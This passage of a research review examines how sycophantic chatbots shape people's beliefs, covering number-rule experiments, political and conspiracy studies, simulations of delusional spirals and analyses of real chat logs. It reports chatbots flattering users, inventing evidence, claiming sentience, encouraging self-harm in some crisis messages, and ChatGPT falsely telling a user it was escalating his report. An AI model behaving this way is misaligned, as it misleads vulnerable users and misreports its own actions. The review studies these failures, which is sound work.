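Batista and Griffiths tested this with a version of the 2-4-6 task, which the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. They told 557 online participants that sets of three numbers followed a hidden rule, and first showed everyone 2-4-6. Participants guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. A chatbot based on GPT-5.1 then gave them a new sequence, and they guessed and rated again, for three rounds in all. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. The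 researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five chatbots.

| Chatbot | How it chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | From a fixed list of even numbers, whatever the user had guessed | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Disconfirming | To fit the true rule but break the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Agreeable | As it liked, with instructions to validate the user enthusiastically | 11.8% | Shown only in a graph |
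| Confirming | To fit both the true rule and the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default | As it liked, with no instructions about sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A hypothetical example shows how these results could arise. A participant sees 2-4-6, guesses that the numbers go up by two, and rates her confidence at 70. The confirming chatbot sends 8-10-12, and her confidence rises to 76. After it sends 20-22-24, she finishes at 80, but her guess is still wrong. The random chatbot might have sent 18-4-30 instead, and she would have had to abandon her rule at once. She might then have noticed that every number so far was even, or guessed something else and rated her confidence at 15.

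The clearest difference was between the random chatbot, with which 29.5 per cent of users discovered the rule, and the default one, with which 5.9 per cent did (p < 0.001), although Batista and Griffiths had not planned this comparison. The random chatbot's users found the rule most often and also lost the most confidence. People can therefore lose confidence while learning, and users who judged these chatbots by how sure they felt afterwards would choose a less helpful one.

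The evidence that confirmation itself prevents discovery is weaker. The confirming and disconfirming chatbots did not differ significantly (p = 0.143), and the default chatbot did significantly worse than the disconfirming one only on a one-sided test (p = 0.043). A chatbot that contradicts people therefore isn't necessarily a good source of evidence. Unlike the random sequences, the disconfirming chatbot's examples depended on the user's guess. To refute "increases by two", it might send 2-8-14, which still rises in equal steps and could lead the user to another rule that is too narrow.

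Confidence changed much more clearly. Among people who never found the rule, it rose by 10.5 points with the confirming chatbot and fell by 15.8 with the disconfirming one. But participants rated their confidence in whichever rule they had just proposed, and that rule could change between rounds. A rise is therefore entrenchment, as defined here, only if the person kept the same guess, because otherwise the figure compares confidence in two different beliefs.

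Dropout was also uneven, with the final confidence rating missing for 16.1 per cent of people with the random chatbot and 1.8 per cent of those with the confirming one. Those who gave up may have been the most confused, but this is unlikely to explain the gap in discovery rates. Even if a fifth of the random group had left and none of them would have found the rule, the group's discovery rate would still have been about 24 per cent, four times the default chatbot's. The average change in confidence is less certain, though a fall of 57 points is large enough to allow for considerable error.

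Users' confidence rose 5.4 points with the default chatbot, a statistically significant increase and equivalent to the confirming chatbot's within limits of about 11 points either way. No group rated the same guess again without seeing new sequences, so some of the rise may come from repeating the question. It also may not be sycophancy in the usual sense. Batista and Griffiths suggest several explanations, including that the model treated the stated guess as a request to check it. The result is the same for the user, because an answer meant only to be relevant can leave out everything that would have corrected them.

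### Political conversations

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, studied opinions that people care about more than abstract number rules. Their three experiments had 3,285 participants in total, with roughly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the experiments' designs.

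In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Three groups talked about gun control, one with a chatbot instructed to validate their perspective, one with a chatbot instructed to question it, and one with a chatbot that had no special instructions. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. Before and after the conversation, participants rated how much they agreed with gun control and how certain they were. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and added abortion, immigration and universal healthcare as topics.

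Sycophantic conversations made attitudes more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable ones did the reverse. In *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, Iyer (2025) reports that the sycophantic chatbot raised extremity by 2.68 points and certainty by 4.04 points, while the disagreeable one lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control. Because there was a control group, this result does not depend on comparing agreement with disagreement, as the result of the quarrel experiments did. The effects are small, about what one would expect from a single short chat about a subject on which people have heard most of the arguments.

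GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had expected it to. The experiments therefore show what a chatbot can do when someone sets it to agree, but give less reason to think that ordinary political chats harden opinions. In the number game, by contrast, the default chatbot was as bad as the confirming one, which suggests that a model's default behavior depends a good deal on the subject.

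The third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some of the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots gave facts, while the others only validated or disagreed. When the chatbots gave facts, the sycophantic ones left people with more extreme views than the disagreeable ones did. Iyer reports no difference in extremity when the chatbots gave no facts. Validation instead affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

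This supports the account of circular evidence, since people's views moved when the chatbot selected facts for them, while praise alone had little effect. It may also help explain why the sycophantic AI in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues made people feel more understood but not more certain. Lena could enjoy hearing that her feelings are valid without becoming more certain. A list of reasons why her brother's remark was unfair is more likely to convince her. In a quarrel, though, comfort and argument are hard to separate, because a statement like "your rest matters" is both.

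Participants who talked to the sycophantic chatbots also became more likely to rate themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. A person who thinks more highly of their own judgment has another reason to hold on to a view, but the available results don't show that the higher self-ratings caused the extra certainty.

Participants judged the sycophantic chatbots to be unbiased and the disagreeable ones to be highly biased, even though the researchers had instructed both to take a side. This casts doubt on the idea that users will protect themselves by discounting slanted advice. In the calculation of Tom's five agreements, Tom avoided false certainty because he suspected that the source always agrees. The participants instead suspected the disagreeable chatbots, which might have corrected them.

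### What the user contributes

Users also help produce one-sided evidence, often without meaning to. In Wason's original task, people made up number sequences and the experimenter told them whether each one fitted the rule. Someone who suspected "increasing even numbers" would typically try 8-10-12 and be told that it fitted. The actual rule was "increasing numbers", so every such test came back positive and the person never found out that odd numbers were allowed too.

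Psychologists call this a positive test strategy. In an influential 1987 paper, Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued that it is often sensible. Batista and Griffiths summarise their argument as saying that the strategy is close to the best way to gather information when what a person is looking for is rare. Whether it misleads depends on how the person's guess relates to the truth. If the guess is too broad, positive tests can show that it is wrong. Someone who guesses "any even numbers" when the rule is "even numbers rising by two" will eventually try a sequence such as 4-10-2 and be told it doesn't fit. But if the guess is too narrow, so that everything that fits it also fits the true rule, positive tests always succeed, and the person takes each success as support.

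Lena's belief that her brother always treats her unfairly has the same weakness. If she looks for times when he was unfair, she will find some, even if he is unfair only once a month and kind the rest of the time. To find out whether he is always unfair, she has to look for times when he was kind. A chatbot that helps her look for the unfair times is doing what she asked, but it isn't helping her test her belief.

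People also put their beliefs into the wording of their questions. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies of this with 9,906 participants. In one, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics, such as caffeine, nuclear energy and crime, and then wrote a search term to learn more. Most terms were neutral, but between 9 and 34 per cent, depending on the topic, leaned in one direction, and the lean matched the writer's prior belief more often than chance would predict. The correlations between belief and lean were modest, from 0.13 to 0.24. When 713 people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, the correlation was 0.34.

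In four of the studies that asked about motives, only 5 to 11 per cent of participants said they had worded their search to confirm what they already believed. The effects remained when Leung and Urminsky excluded these participants.

The wording of a query can affect people's beliefs by changing the answer they get. In one study, 774 people read an answer that ChatGPT had given to one of two opposite queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". Since the researchers assigned the queries at random, the groups should have started with similar beliefs. Afterwards, their beliefs differed in the direction of the queries, by about half a standard deviation for nuclear energy, petrol prices and crime. The answers had this effect even though they acknowledged the other side. For example, someone who asks about the benefits of caffeine reads mostly about benefits, and a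 caution about insomnia at the end doesn't cancel them out.

This effect doesn't require sycophancy, since a search engine has the same effect when it returns the pages most relevant to "caffeine health risks". A sycophantic chatbot adds to it by leaning towards the user's view even when the question is neutral, if the user has revealed that view elsewhere in the conversation.

Searching more didn't help much either, as people who ran a second search of their own were no less attached to their earlier beliefs than people who ran one. When Leung and Urminsky asked participants beforehand to consider what the opposite search term might have shown, the gap between the two groups shrank by about half. Changing the answers worked better in another study, in which 793 people asked a chatbot about age and mental ability. The researchers instructed the chatbot to give some of them several perspectives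 instead of the most relevant answer. These people had more positive beliefs about ageing afterwards than the others (3.98 against 3.40 on the rating scale), and rated their answers just as useful and relevant.

These studies measured the direction of people's beliefs, not how certain they were. They show that narrow questions can leave a belief unchanged when broader information would have changed it. This matters to the loop even if certainty doesn't rise, because the user never sees the correction that might have stopped it.

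### When a conversation weakens a belief

The same kind of conversation can also weaken beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, *Science*, 2024), participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for it, and a chatbot then answered those reasons with counterevidence. The average reductions in belief were unusually large, at 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations in the two experiments. Many researchers had assumed that facts could do little to change such beliefs, which they saw as serving people's need for identity or belonging.

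In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) repeated the experiment, changing one feature at a time to find out what produced the effect. In the first of two new studies, 1,290 believers began with an average confidence of about 82 out of 100, and the standard conversation lowered it by 10.9 points.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
| --- | --- |
| Standard | 10.9 |
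| Chatbot informs and doesn't try to persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Presented to the participant as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participant knows the chatbot will try to change their mind | 9.1 |
| Chatbot tries to persuade without facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts was clearly weaker than the standard one. The study could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, so tone and framing may have smaller effects that it missed. Still, when the chatbot told people that their theory was false and tried to persuade them with stories and emotional appeals instead of facts, their beliefs changed little. Agreement alone had also had little effect in the political experiment.

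In the second study, with GPT-5.2 and 903 believers, the standard conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 points for people who talked about something unrelated. A single message written in reply to the person's own reasons lowered it by 11.8 points. Most people still believed their theory afterwards, but less firmly. Of those who began above the midpoint of the scale, 23 per cent ended below it in this study and 17 per cent in the first. Both studies measured belief straight after the conversation, so they don't show whether the effect lasts.

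The effect is smaller for theories about recent events. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) covers theories about the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. In both cases, belief was about 7 points lower after a debunking conversation than after an irrelevant one. The debunking conversation also lowered belief more than a fixed list of information did, by 5.6 and 6.5 points, which suggests that fitting the evidence to the person's own reasons helps.

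A chatbot can fit its evidence to a person to mislead them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot instructed to argue for or against it. In the first of four studies, 1,092 people talked to a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it, and the two changes did not differ significantly in size. Ordinary GPT-4o produced almost the same results, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. The direction of the effect therefore depended on the instructions, and conversation with an AI had no built-in tendency to correct people or to confirm their beliefs.

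One participant began 49 per cent sure that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. GPT-4o endorsed the idea and made up evidence for it. The participant's messages went from tentative concern to a call to stand up to people in power, and by the end of the conversation they were 99 per cent sure. A second conversation that rebutted the false claims lowered this to 10 per cent. Corrections also lowered belief across the whole group, leaving people in the first study about 6 points below where they had started.

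People also gave higher ratings to the chatbot that argued for the theory. They rated its arguments as stronger (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5), said it gave them more new information, and found it more collaborative. Trust in AI rose in both groups, but slightly more among people who talked to this chatbot (0.52 against 0.37 points on a seven-point scale). These people would have been worse off without the more truthful chatbot, but they could not have learned this from their own ratings.

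When the researchers instructed ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, the effect of promoting conspiracy theories fell by roughly two-thirds, to a 4.6-point rise in belief, while debunking still lowered belief by 11.0 points. In about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't, and often argued against it instead. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories even when told that it could invent evidence, and belief fell by 14 points among people assigned to hear it argue in favour. But in the first study, belief rose by 10.7 points even in the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims. A chatbot can lead someone to a false conclusion with true statements by selecting suggestive ones and leaving out context.

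These participants were unsure at the start, with an average belief of about 55, so the study shows that a chatbot can turn uncertainty into belief. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues leave to future work whether a chatbot can also entrench the beliefs of people who already hold them.

Trust in AI seems to strengthen the effect of whatever a chatbot argues, but chatbots can also persuade people who have little trust in AI. In three pooled experiments by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, people who trusted AI more before the conversation changed their minds more, by about 2 extra points for each point on a seven-point trust scale. People with low trust still moved by about 11 points. In the studies by Pelrine and others, people who trusted AI more were easier to move in either direction, whereas frequent users were harder to move. The researchers measured trust beforehand, so the change in belief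 can't have produced it, though some other trait could explain both.

In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot that opposed people's views earned less trust than the others but shifted opinions more. Disagreement doesn't always change minds, however. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), which had 336 participants, some people with extreme views appeared to hold them more firmly when a chatbot disagreed. This observation comes from an exploratory reading of the conversations, and it contrasts with *Just the Facts*, where belief fell even among the fifth of participants who had been most convinced.

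### An agreeable chatbot that narrowed differences

These chatbots all had instructions to push in one direction. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* tests something closer to everyday use, and its results are the strongest evidence against the idea that ordinary sycophancy entrenches people. In the study, 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how much money to give a stranger, how to invest, or how to estimate a tax bill. They first said which way they were leaning. They then chatted for about three minutes with a chatbot designed to resemble ChatGPT for some decisions, and with a more sycophantic version for others. For the rest, they used no chatbot.

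The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap between people who made the same decisions alone. If users had taken the chatbot's considerations at face value, the gap should have widened. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82 per cent had expected it to widen.

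People also became more confident that they had made the best decision for them. Because that decision had often moved away from their original leaning, the added confidence was not entrenchment, though it can look the same on a questionnaire. They did not become significantly more certain that the right answer lay on the side they had first favoured. On tasks with a correct answer, they also became somewhat more accurate, so part of the added confidence had a basis.

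More sycophancy did some harm. In the more sycophantic version, 77 per cent of the considerations supported the user, and the narrowing almost disappeared. Even then, people ended up no further apart than those who had used no chatbot. The share of supporting considerations predicted the outcome better than agreement or flattery did, which again suggests that the content of the answers mattered more than their warmth.

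The researchers suggest that people expect some slant and allow for it. In their model, users who know how much a chatbot favors their views can still learn from it, and sycophancy misleads them only when it is unexpected. The narrowing was weaker among people who used AI less than weekly, which supports this explanation because they may know less about how agreeable AI tends to be. The explanation fits less well with the study by Rathje and colleagues, in which participants judged sycophantic chatbots to be unbiased.

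People may become more certain mainly because they don't hear the facts against their view, a simpler explanation that also fits most of the results. Even with a 62 per cent lean, nearly four in ten considerations went against the user, and some were probably new to them. The confirming chatbot in the number game never sent a sequence that contradicted the user's guess, and Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts polarised opinions. How much more certain Lena becomes may therefore depend less on whether the chatbot sides with her than on whether it also mentions that her brother had been counting on her since the week before.

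## What happens over long conversations

In most of the experiments described so far, people exchanged only a few messages with a chatbot. The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues lasted three weeks, but each conversation began with an empty chat history. A loop needs time to build, so these designs could easily miss one. Evidence on longer exchanges comes from computer simulations and from the chat logs of people who developed delusions while using chatbots. The simulations show that even a perfectly rational user can get caught in a loop. In the logs, users and chatbots seem to reinforce each other's false claims, but nobody knows whether these people would have stayed well without the chatbot.

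### A simulated conversation, step by step

Chandra and colleagues simulate a user who wants to know whether a claim is true. In their example, she wonders whether vaccines are dangerous. Vaccines are safe, but she starts out giving each answer a 50 per cent chance of being right. Each round of the conversation has four steps.

1. The user states a view, chosen at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so in 70 per cent of such rounds.
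2. The chatbot privately draws two facts, such as the day's headlines about vaccines. Because vaccines are safe, each fact has a 3/5 chance of suggesting safety and a 2/5 chance of suggesting danger. If vaccines were dangerous, these chances would be reversed.
3. The chatbot reports one item. An impartial chatbot picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic one reports whatever will most strengthen the view the user has just stated, and makes it up if necessary.
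4. The user revises her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Chandra and colleagues varied the share of rounds in which the chatbot was sycophantic from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten, and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic delusional spiral if the user ever became at least 99 per cent sure of the false answer.

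A report of danger is (3/5) / (2/5) = 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe. Each report of danger therefore multiplies the user's odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.5, and each report of safety divides them by 1.5. She starts at odds of 1 to 1, and 99 per cent certainty means odds of 99 to 1. Since 1.5¹¹ is about 86 and 1.5¹² is about 130, she passes 99 per cent certainty once reports of danger outnumber reports of safety by 12.

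The feedback comes from the first step. One report of danger raises her belief to 60 per cent, which makes her more likely to mention danger in the next round, and a sycophantic chatbot will then confirm it again. A lead of three reports raises her belief to 77 per cent, and a lead of six raises it to 92 per cent. When the chatbot is sycophantic in every round, half of all users end up deluded. The other half become just as sure of the truth, but only because they happened to lean that way early on. A user whose first statement is the false one has about a 74 per cent chance of ending up deluded, rising to about 97 per cent once the false view is three reports ahead.

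The next table compares four chatbots, each following its strategy in every round. Its figures follow from the settings by direct calculation.

| Chatbot | Next report supports the false view, if the user is 50% sure of it | The same, if the user is 90% sure of it | Users deluded within 100 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Impartial | 40% | 40% | Under 1% |
| Invents reports at random | 50% | 50% | About 23% |
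| Sycophantic, free to invent | 50% | 90% | About 50% |
| Sycophantic, limited to true facts | 40% | 59% | About 15% |

The chatbot that invents reports at random is a useful comparison because it produces falsehoods without the feedback. Its reports don't depend on what the user says, so her growing belief can't influence the next report. It still misleads some people by chance, but the sycophantic chatbot misleads about twice as many. The experiment proposed earlier for Lena is similar, because the chatbot is never told that she has become more certain.

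The chatbot limited to true facts is the more realistic worry, because developers can reduce fabrication without reducing sycophancy. In each round, it can choose only between the two facts it drew. If the user says that vaccines are dangerous, it can support her whenever at least one fact points that way, which happens in 1 − (3/5)² = 64 per cent of rounds. If she says that they are safe, it reports danger only when both facts point to danger, in 16 per cent of rounds. At first, the reports move her towards the truth on average. But once she is more than about 71 per cent sure of the false view, true reports move her further from the truth on average. Even when this chatbot was sycophantic in only a tenth of rounds, Chandra and colleagues found significantly more spirals than with an impartial one.

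The simulated user trusts the chatbot fully throughout, so the conversation loop described at the start can run even when agreement doesn't raise trust.

However, Chandra and colleagues note that a user who starts closer to the truth is less likely to spiral, and the risk falls steeply. With a fully sycophantic chatbot that can invent reports, a user who starts 30 per cent sure of the false view has about a 9 per cent chance of delusion. For one who starts at 10 per cent, the chance is about 1 in 4,000, because she nearly always states the true view and the chatbot confirms it. The model therefore explains how an undecided person could become certain of something false, but it gives much less reason to expect a chatbot to talk people into ideas they consider far-fetched.

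That reassurance depends on people mentioning ideas in proportion to how strongly they believe them. But people also bring up ideas because they are exciting or frightening. A user who gives a theory a 10 per cent chance but asks about it in every message would need only 17 confirmations to become 99 per cent sure.

### Distrust as a brake

So far the user has assumed that the chatbot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues also simulated an informed user, who knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot would behave but not how often this one behaves that way. She starts by treating every rate of sycophancy from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, and in each round she revises her beliefs about both the vaccines and the chatbot. She is more careful than Tom, who allowed for a source that always agrees.

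Informed users spiral much less often at every level of sycophancy. On average, they correctly learn how sycophantic their chatbot is. If it is highly sycophantic and free to make things up, they notice that its reports follow what they say, so they give those reports little weight and their confidence stays near 50 per cent. They don't learn the truth, because they have no reliable source, but most avoid becoming certain of a falsehood.

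The brake works best when the sycophancy is blatant. When a chatbot that can invent reports was sycophantic in 10 to 50 per cent of rounds, spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. From 60 per cent upwards, spirals became less common. A moderately sycophantic chatbot is more dangerous to this user because it is often informative, so she has good reason to keep listening.

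When the chatbot could state only true facts, the rate of spirals kept rising with sycophancy, and was significantly above the impartial chatbot's rate once sycophancy reached 20 per cent. Among informed users, this chatbot caused more spirals than the one that invents facts. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selecting facts is harder to detect statistically than inventing them. In 36 per cent of rounds, both available facts point against the user's false view, so even a fully sycophantic chatbot has to contradict the user. Those contradictions make it look honest, which supports their explanation.

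Learned distrust can therefore reverse one link of the loop, so that more agreement eventually leads to less trust. It is uncertain whether real chatbots agree blatantly enough to trigger this. As an order-of-magnitude estimate, Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark in which leading models were sycophantic 50 to 70 per cent of the time. In the simulation, distrust began to prevail at a rate within that range, but only when the chatbot invented things.

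Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal user as an upper limit on how well people could resist. The participants who judged sycophantic political chatbots to be unbiased show that people are certainly worse at this kind of inference. But the simulated user is also worse off than most people in one way. She learns only from the chatbot, whereas Lena has a brother, a friend and her own memory of the day to draw on. The simulations show which changes make a spiral more or less likely, but their rates can't be used as forecasts for real users, whose rates could be higher or lower.

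### What the logs contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines some of the worst real cases, using the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Many of these people came from the Human Line Project, which supports people in this position, and some had already told their stories to journalists. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o.

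*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses the transcripts of Allan Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT, which encouraged his delusions for nearly a month. The transcripts run to more than a million words, longer than the seven Harry Potter books combined. Brooks came to believe, among other things, that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet. When he recognised what had happened and asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI, it falsely told him that it was escalating the matter internally.

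Nine of the 19 logs that Moore and colleagues studied involved pseudoscientific theories, for instance about faster-than-light travel, and nine involved the idea that the AI was sentient. They used a language model to apply 28 labels to the messages, including labels for users endorsing a delusion and chatbots claiming to have feelings. The model labelled 15.5 per cent of users' messages as delusional and 37.5 per cent of chatbots' messages as attributing grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. One chatbot told a user that their idea was "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2 per cent of their messages.

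More than 70 per cent of chatbot messages carried at least one of the labels grouped under sycophancy. But the group includes reflective summaries, which appeared in 36.3 per cent of chatbot messages. In these, a chatbot repeats what the user said to show that it has understood, which a good listener also does without flattering anyone. Moore and colleagues also had no ordinary conversations for comparison, so we can't tell from the figure whether these chats were more sycophantic than most.

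After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it in the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. After either of them expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation lasted more than twice as long on average. As with the heavy users in the MIT and OpenAI trial, the direction of cause and effect is unclear. Romantic messages might hold people's attention, or people already absorbed in a conversation might be more likely to send them.

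The chatbots responded inconsistently to people in crisis. Two researchers confirmed that users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 per cent of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 per cent.

### Who influences whom

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) examined whether one party's messages influence the other's, which the proportions of delusional messages don't show. They used 390,447 messages from the logs of 19 people, drawn largely from the same support organisation. They labelled each message as endorsing a delusion or not, then modelled how earlier messages changed the chance that a later one would be delusional. The model included four pathways of influence: from the user to the chatbot, from the chatbot to the user, and from each party's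 earlier messages to its own later ones.

Each delusional message gives a push along two pathways, one to its sender and one to the other party. The push then fades by a constant proportion with every turn taken by whoever is being influenced. Pushes that arrive before earlier ones have faded add together. In simplified form, the model for the user's next message is

log-odds of a delusional message = baseline + β₁ × (remaining push from the chatbot) + β₂ × (remaining push from the user)

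The chatbot's messages have an equation of the same form. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so adding 0.5 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by 1.65, and adding 1 multiplies them by 2.72. The coefficients β measure how strong an influence is, and the half-lives measure how long it lasts. The two middle columns of this table show the remaining influence, calculated from the coefficients and half-lives.

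| Pathway | Coefficient | Half-life in turns | Left after one turn | Left after three turns | Average accumulated influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.25 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| User to own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 1.09 |

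Users had a strong but brief influence on the chatbot, while its influence on them was weaker but lasted longer. A single message from the chatbot had little effect. A typical user's baseline chance of sending a delusional message was about 5 per cent, and the remaining effect of one delusional message from the chatbot after a turn would raise it to about 8 per cent. The effect grew because the chatbots sent 59,822 delusional messages, compared with the users' 27,677.

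The chatbot's influence on itself was by far the largest in total. In about a quarter of its messages, the combined influence of its earlier messages multiplied the odds of endorsing a delusion by more than seven. Users' influence on themselves was that strong in under 3 per cent of their messages. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel because it sustains delusions that people start.

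A plausible explanation for this is that a chatbot's own earlier replies are part of the text it continues. Once it has called a theory a breakthrough, a consistent reply will treat the theory as one. If so, even a model that agrees less with users could sustain a delusion after a single bad reply. Mehta and colleagues recommend testing whether chatbots can recover from their own mistakes. Starting a new conversation should help by removing the old text, but users can carry it over. One person in the logs asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into one conversation after another.

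Mehta and colleagues tested for a loop by comparing the full model with one in which the chatbot echoes the user's delusions but does not influence the user. The full model fitted the data significantly better (χ² = 2,988, 3 degrees of freedom, p < 0.001). But with roughly 181,000 user messages, even a slight improvement would be highly significant. The full model gave the observed labels a probability about 0.8 per cent higher per message, on average. The chatbot's messages clearly help predict the user's next one, but most of what users write depends on other things.

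Prediction also doesn't establish influence. Mehta and colleagues rely on time order, because causes come before effects, but they acknowledge that an unmeasured cause could still produce the pattern. Errors in the labels make this more likely. Compared with the majority view of three human raters, a third of the user messages that the language model flagged as delusional were false alarms, and the model missed a fifth of the messages that the raters identified as delusional.

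A hypothetical case shows why these errors matter. Suppose a user is equally likely to be delusional or not, and nothing the chatbot writes can change that. The chatbot's messages reflect the user's state, and each message from the user or the chatbot gets a label that matches this state 80 per cent of the time. When the user's last message is labelled delusional, the user's next message will be too 76 per cent of the time if the chatbot's reply also has that label, but only 50 per cent of the time if it doesn't. This difference arises because the reply's label is a second measurement of the user's state, but it could be mistaken for a strong influence of the chatbot on the user.

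The labelling method could add to this problem. The language model read the three preceding messages before labelling each one, so a delusional reply from the chatbot could have made the user's next message look more delusional than it was. The model of influence also has a separate baseline for each person, but not for each conversation. If someone devotes a whole conversation to a delusional theory, both parties will keep producing delusional messages because of the topic, which may explain some of the apparent self-influence.

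The sample also limits the result. People joined largely because they felt a chatbot had harmed them, so the sample is unlikely to include those whose delusions faded after a sceptical reply. Mehta and colleagues modelled only endorsements of delusions and left the effect of refusals and corrections to future work. Even if the logs are typical of severe cases, they may not represent the average user.

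Dohnány and colleagues avoided some of these problems by simulating 300 dialogues and controlling both sides, though each conversation had only ten turns and no real people took part. It is encouraging that this study and the previous one both found influence in both directions, but the previous one lacked experimental control.

### Length and memory

Researchers can at least experiment on the chatbot's side of a long conversation. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took passages of up to 20 messages from 18 people's logs and had newer models reply to each of the user's messages in turn. For each reply, the models received the original conversation up to that point, including the original chatbot's replies. A language model then scored the new replies for 16 behaviours.

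| Replies showing the behaviour | Original chatbots | GPT-4o, run again | GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophantic | 62% | 36% | About 21% |
| Delusional | 86% | 50% | 16% |
| Romantic or friendly attachment | 67% | 36% | 11% |

GPT-5.4 did much better, but the middle column shows that changes to the model don't explain all of the improvement. Most of the original replies came from GPT-4o, which behaved much better the second time. Moore and colleagues had selected passages where the original chatbot behaved badly, so a fresh reply would tend to be less extreme. The original chatbots may also have had hidden instructions or memories of earlier conversations that the test left out. Newer or larger models were not always better. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave delusional replies 64 per cent of the time, more than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

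The researchers then gave GPT-5.4 more of the earlier conversation. An extra 100 messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and attachment by about 6, even after allowing for how often the earlier replies had shown the same behaviour, but had no clear effect on sycophancy. With an extra 350 messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent. Part of such differences may reflect which conversations run long, because only messages from late in a conversation have 350 others before them. Still, a short test would probably make this model look safer than it is in long conversations, which matter most.

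Other models respond differently to long conversations. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), research assistants read simulated conversations between chatbots and a delusional user. They described GPT-4o as growing more sycophantic as the conversation went on. One noted that GPT-5 somewhat reinforced delusions in the first few turns, then did more to redirect the user and suggest seeking help. These are individual remarks, not measurements, but a study from City University of New York and King's College London found a similar split. According to Slashdot's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User To Test Chatbot Safety*, the safest models, Claude and the newest GPT, became more cautious the longer they talked to a simulated delusional user, while Grok and Gemini did worst. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) notes that the study covered only five models and used a script that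 adapted to their replies, so they didn't all face the same conversation.

A long history gives a model more evidence that something is wrong, but also more bad text to continue. How it responds may depend on what it infers about the user. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) examined eight real transcripts of delusional spirals, each more than 500 turns long. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the assumptions about the user that the researchers expected to encourage sycophancy grew stronger as the conversations progressed.

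Memory can have a much larger effect than conversation length. Many chatbots store a profile of the user, a short summary of facts and preferences that carries over into new conversations. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 US students use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten everyday quarrels, rewritten from Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models answered with no history, with a student's whole conversation, or with a memory profile distilled from it. The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done something wrong.

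| Model | Sycophantic replies without history | Change with the whole conversation | Change with a memory profile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
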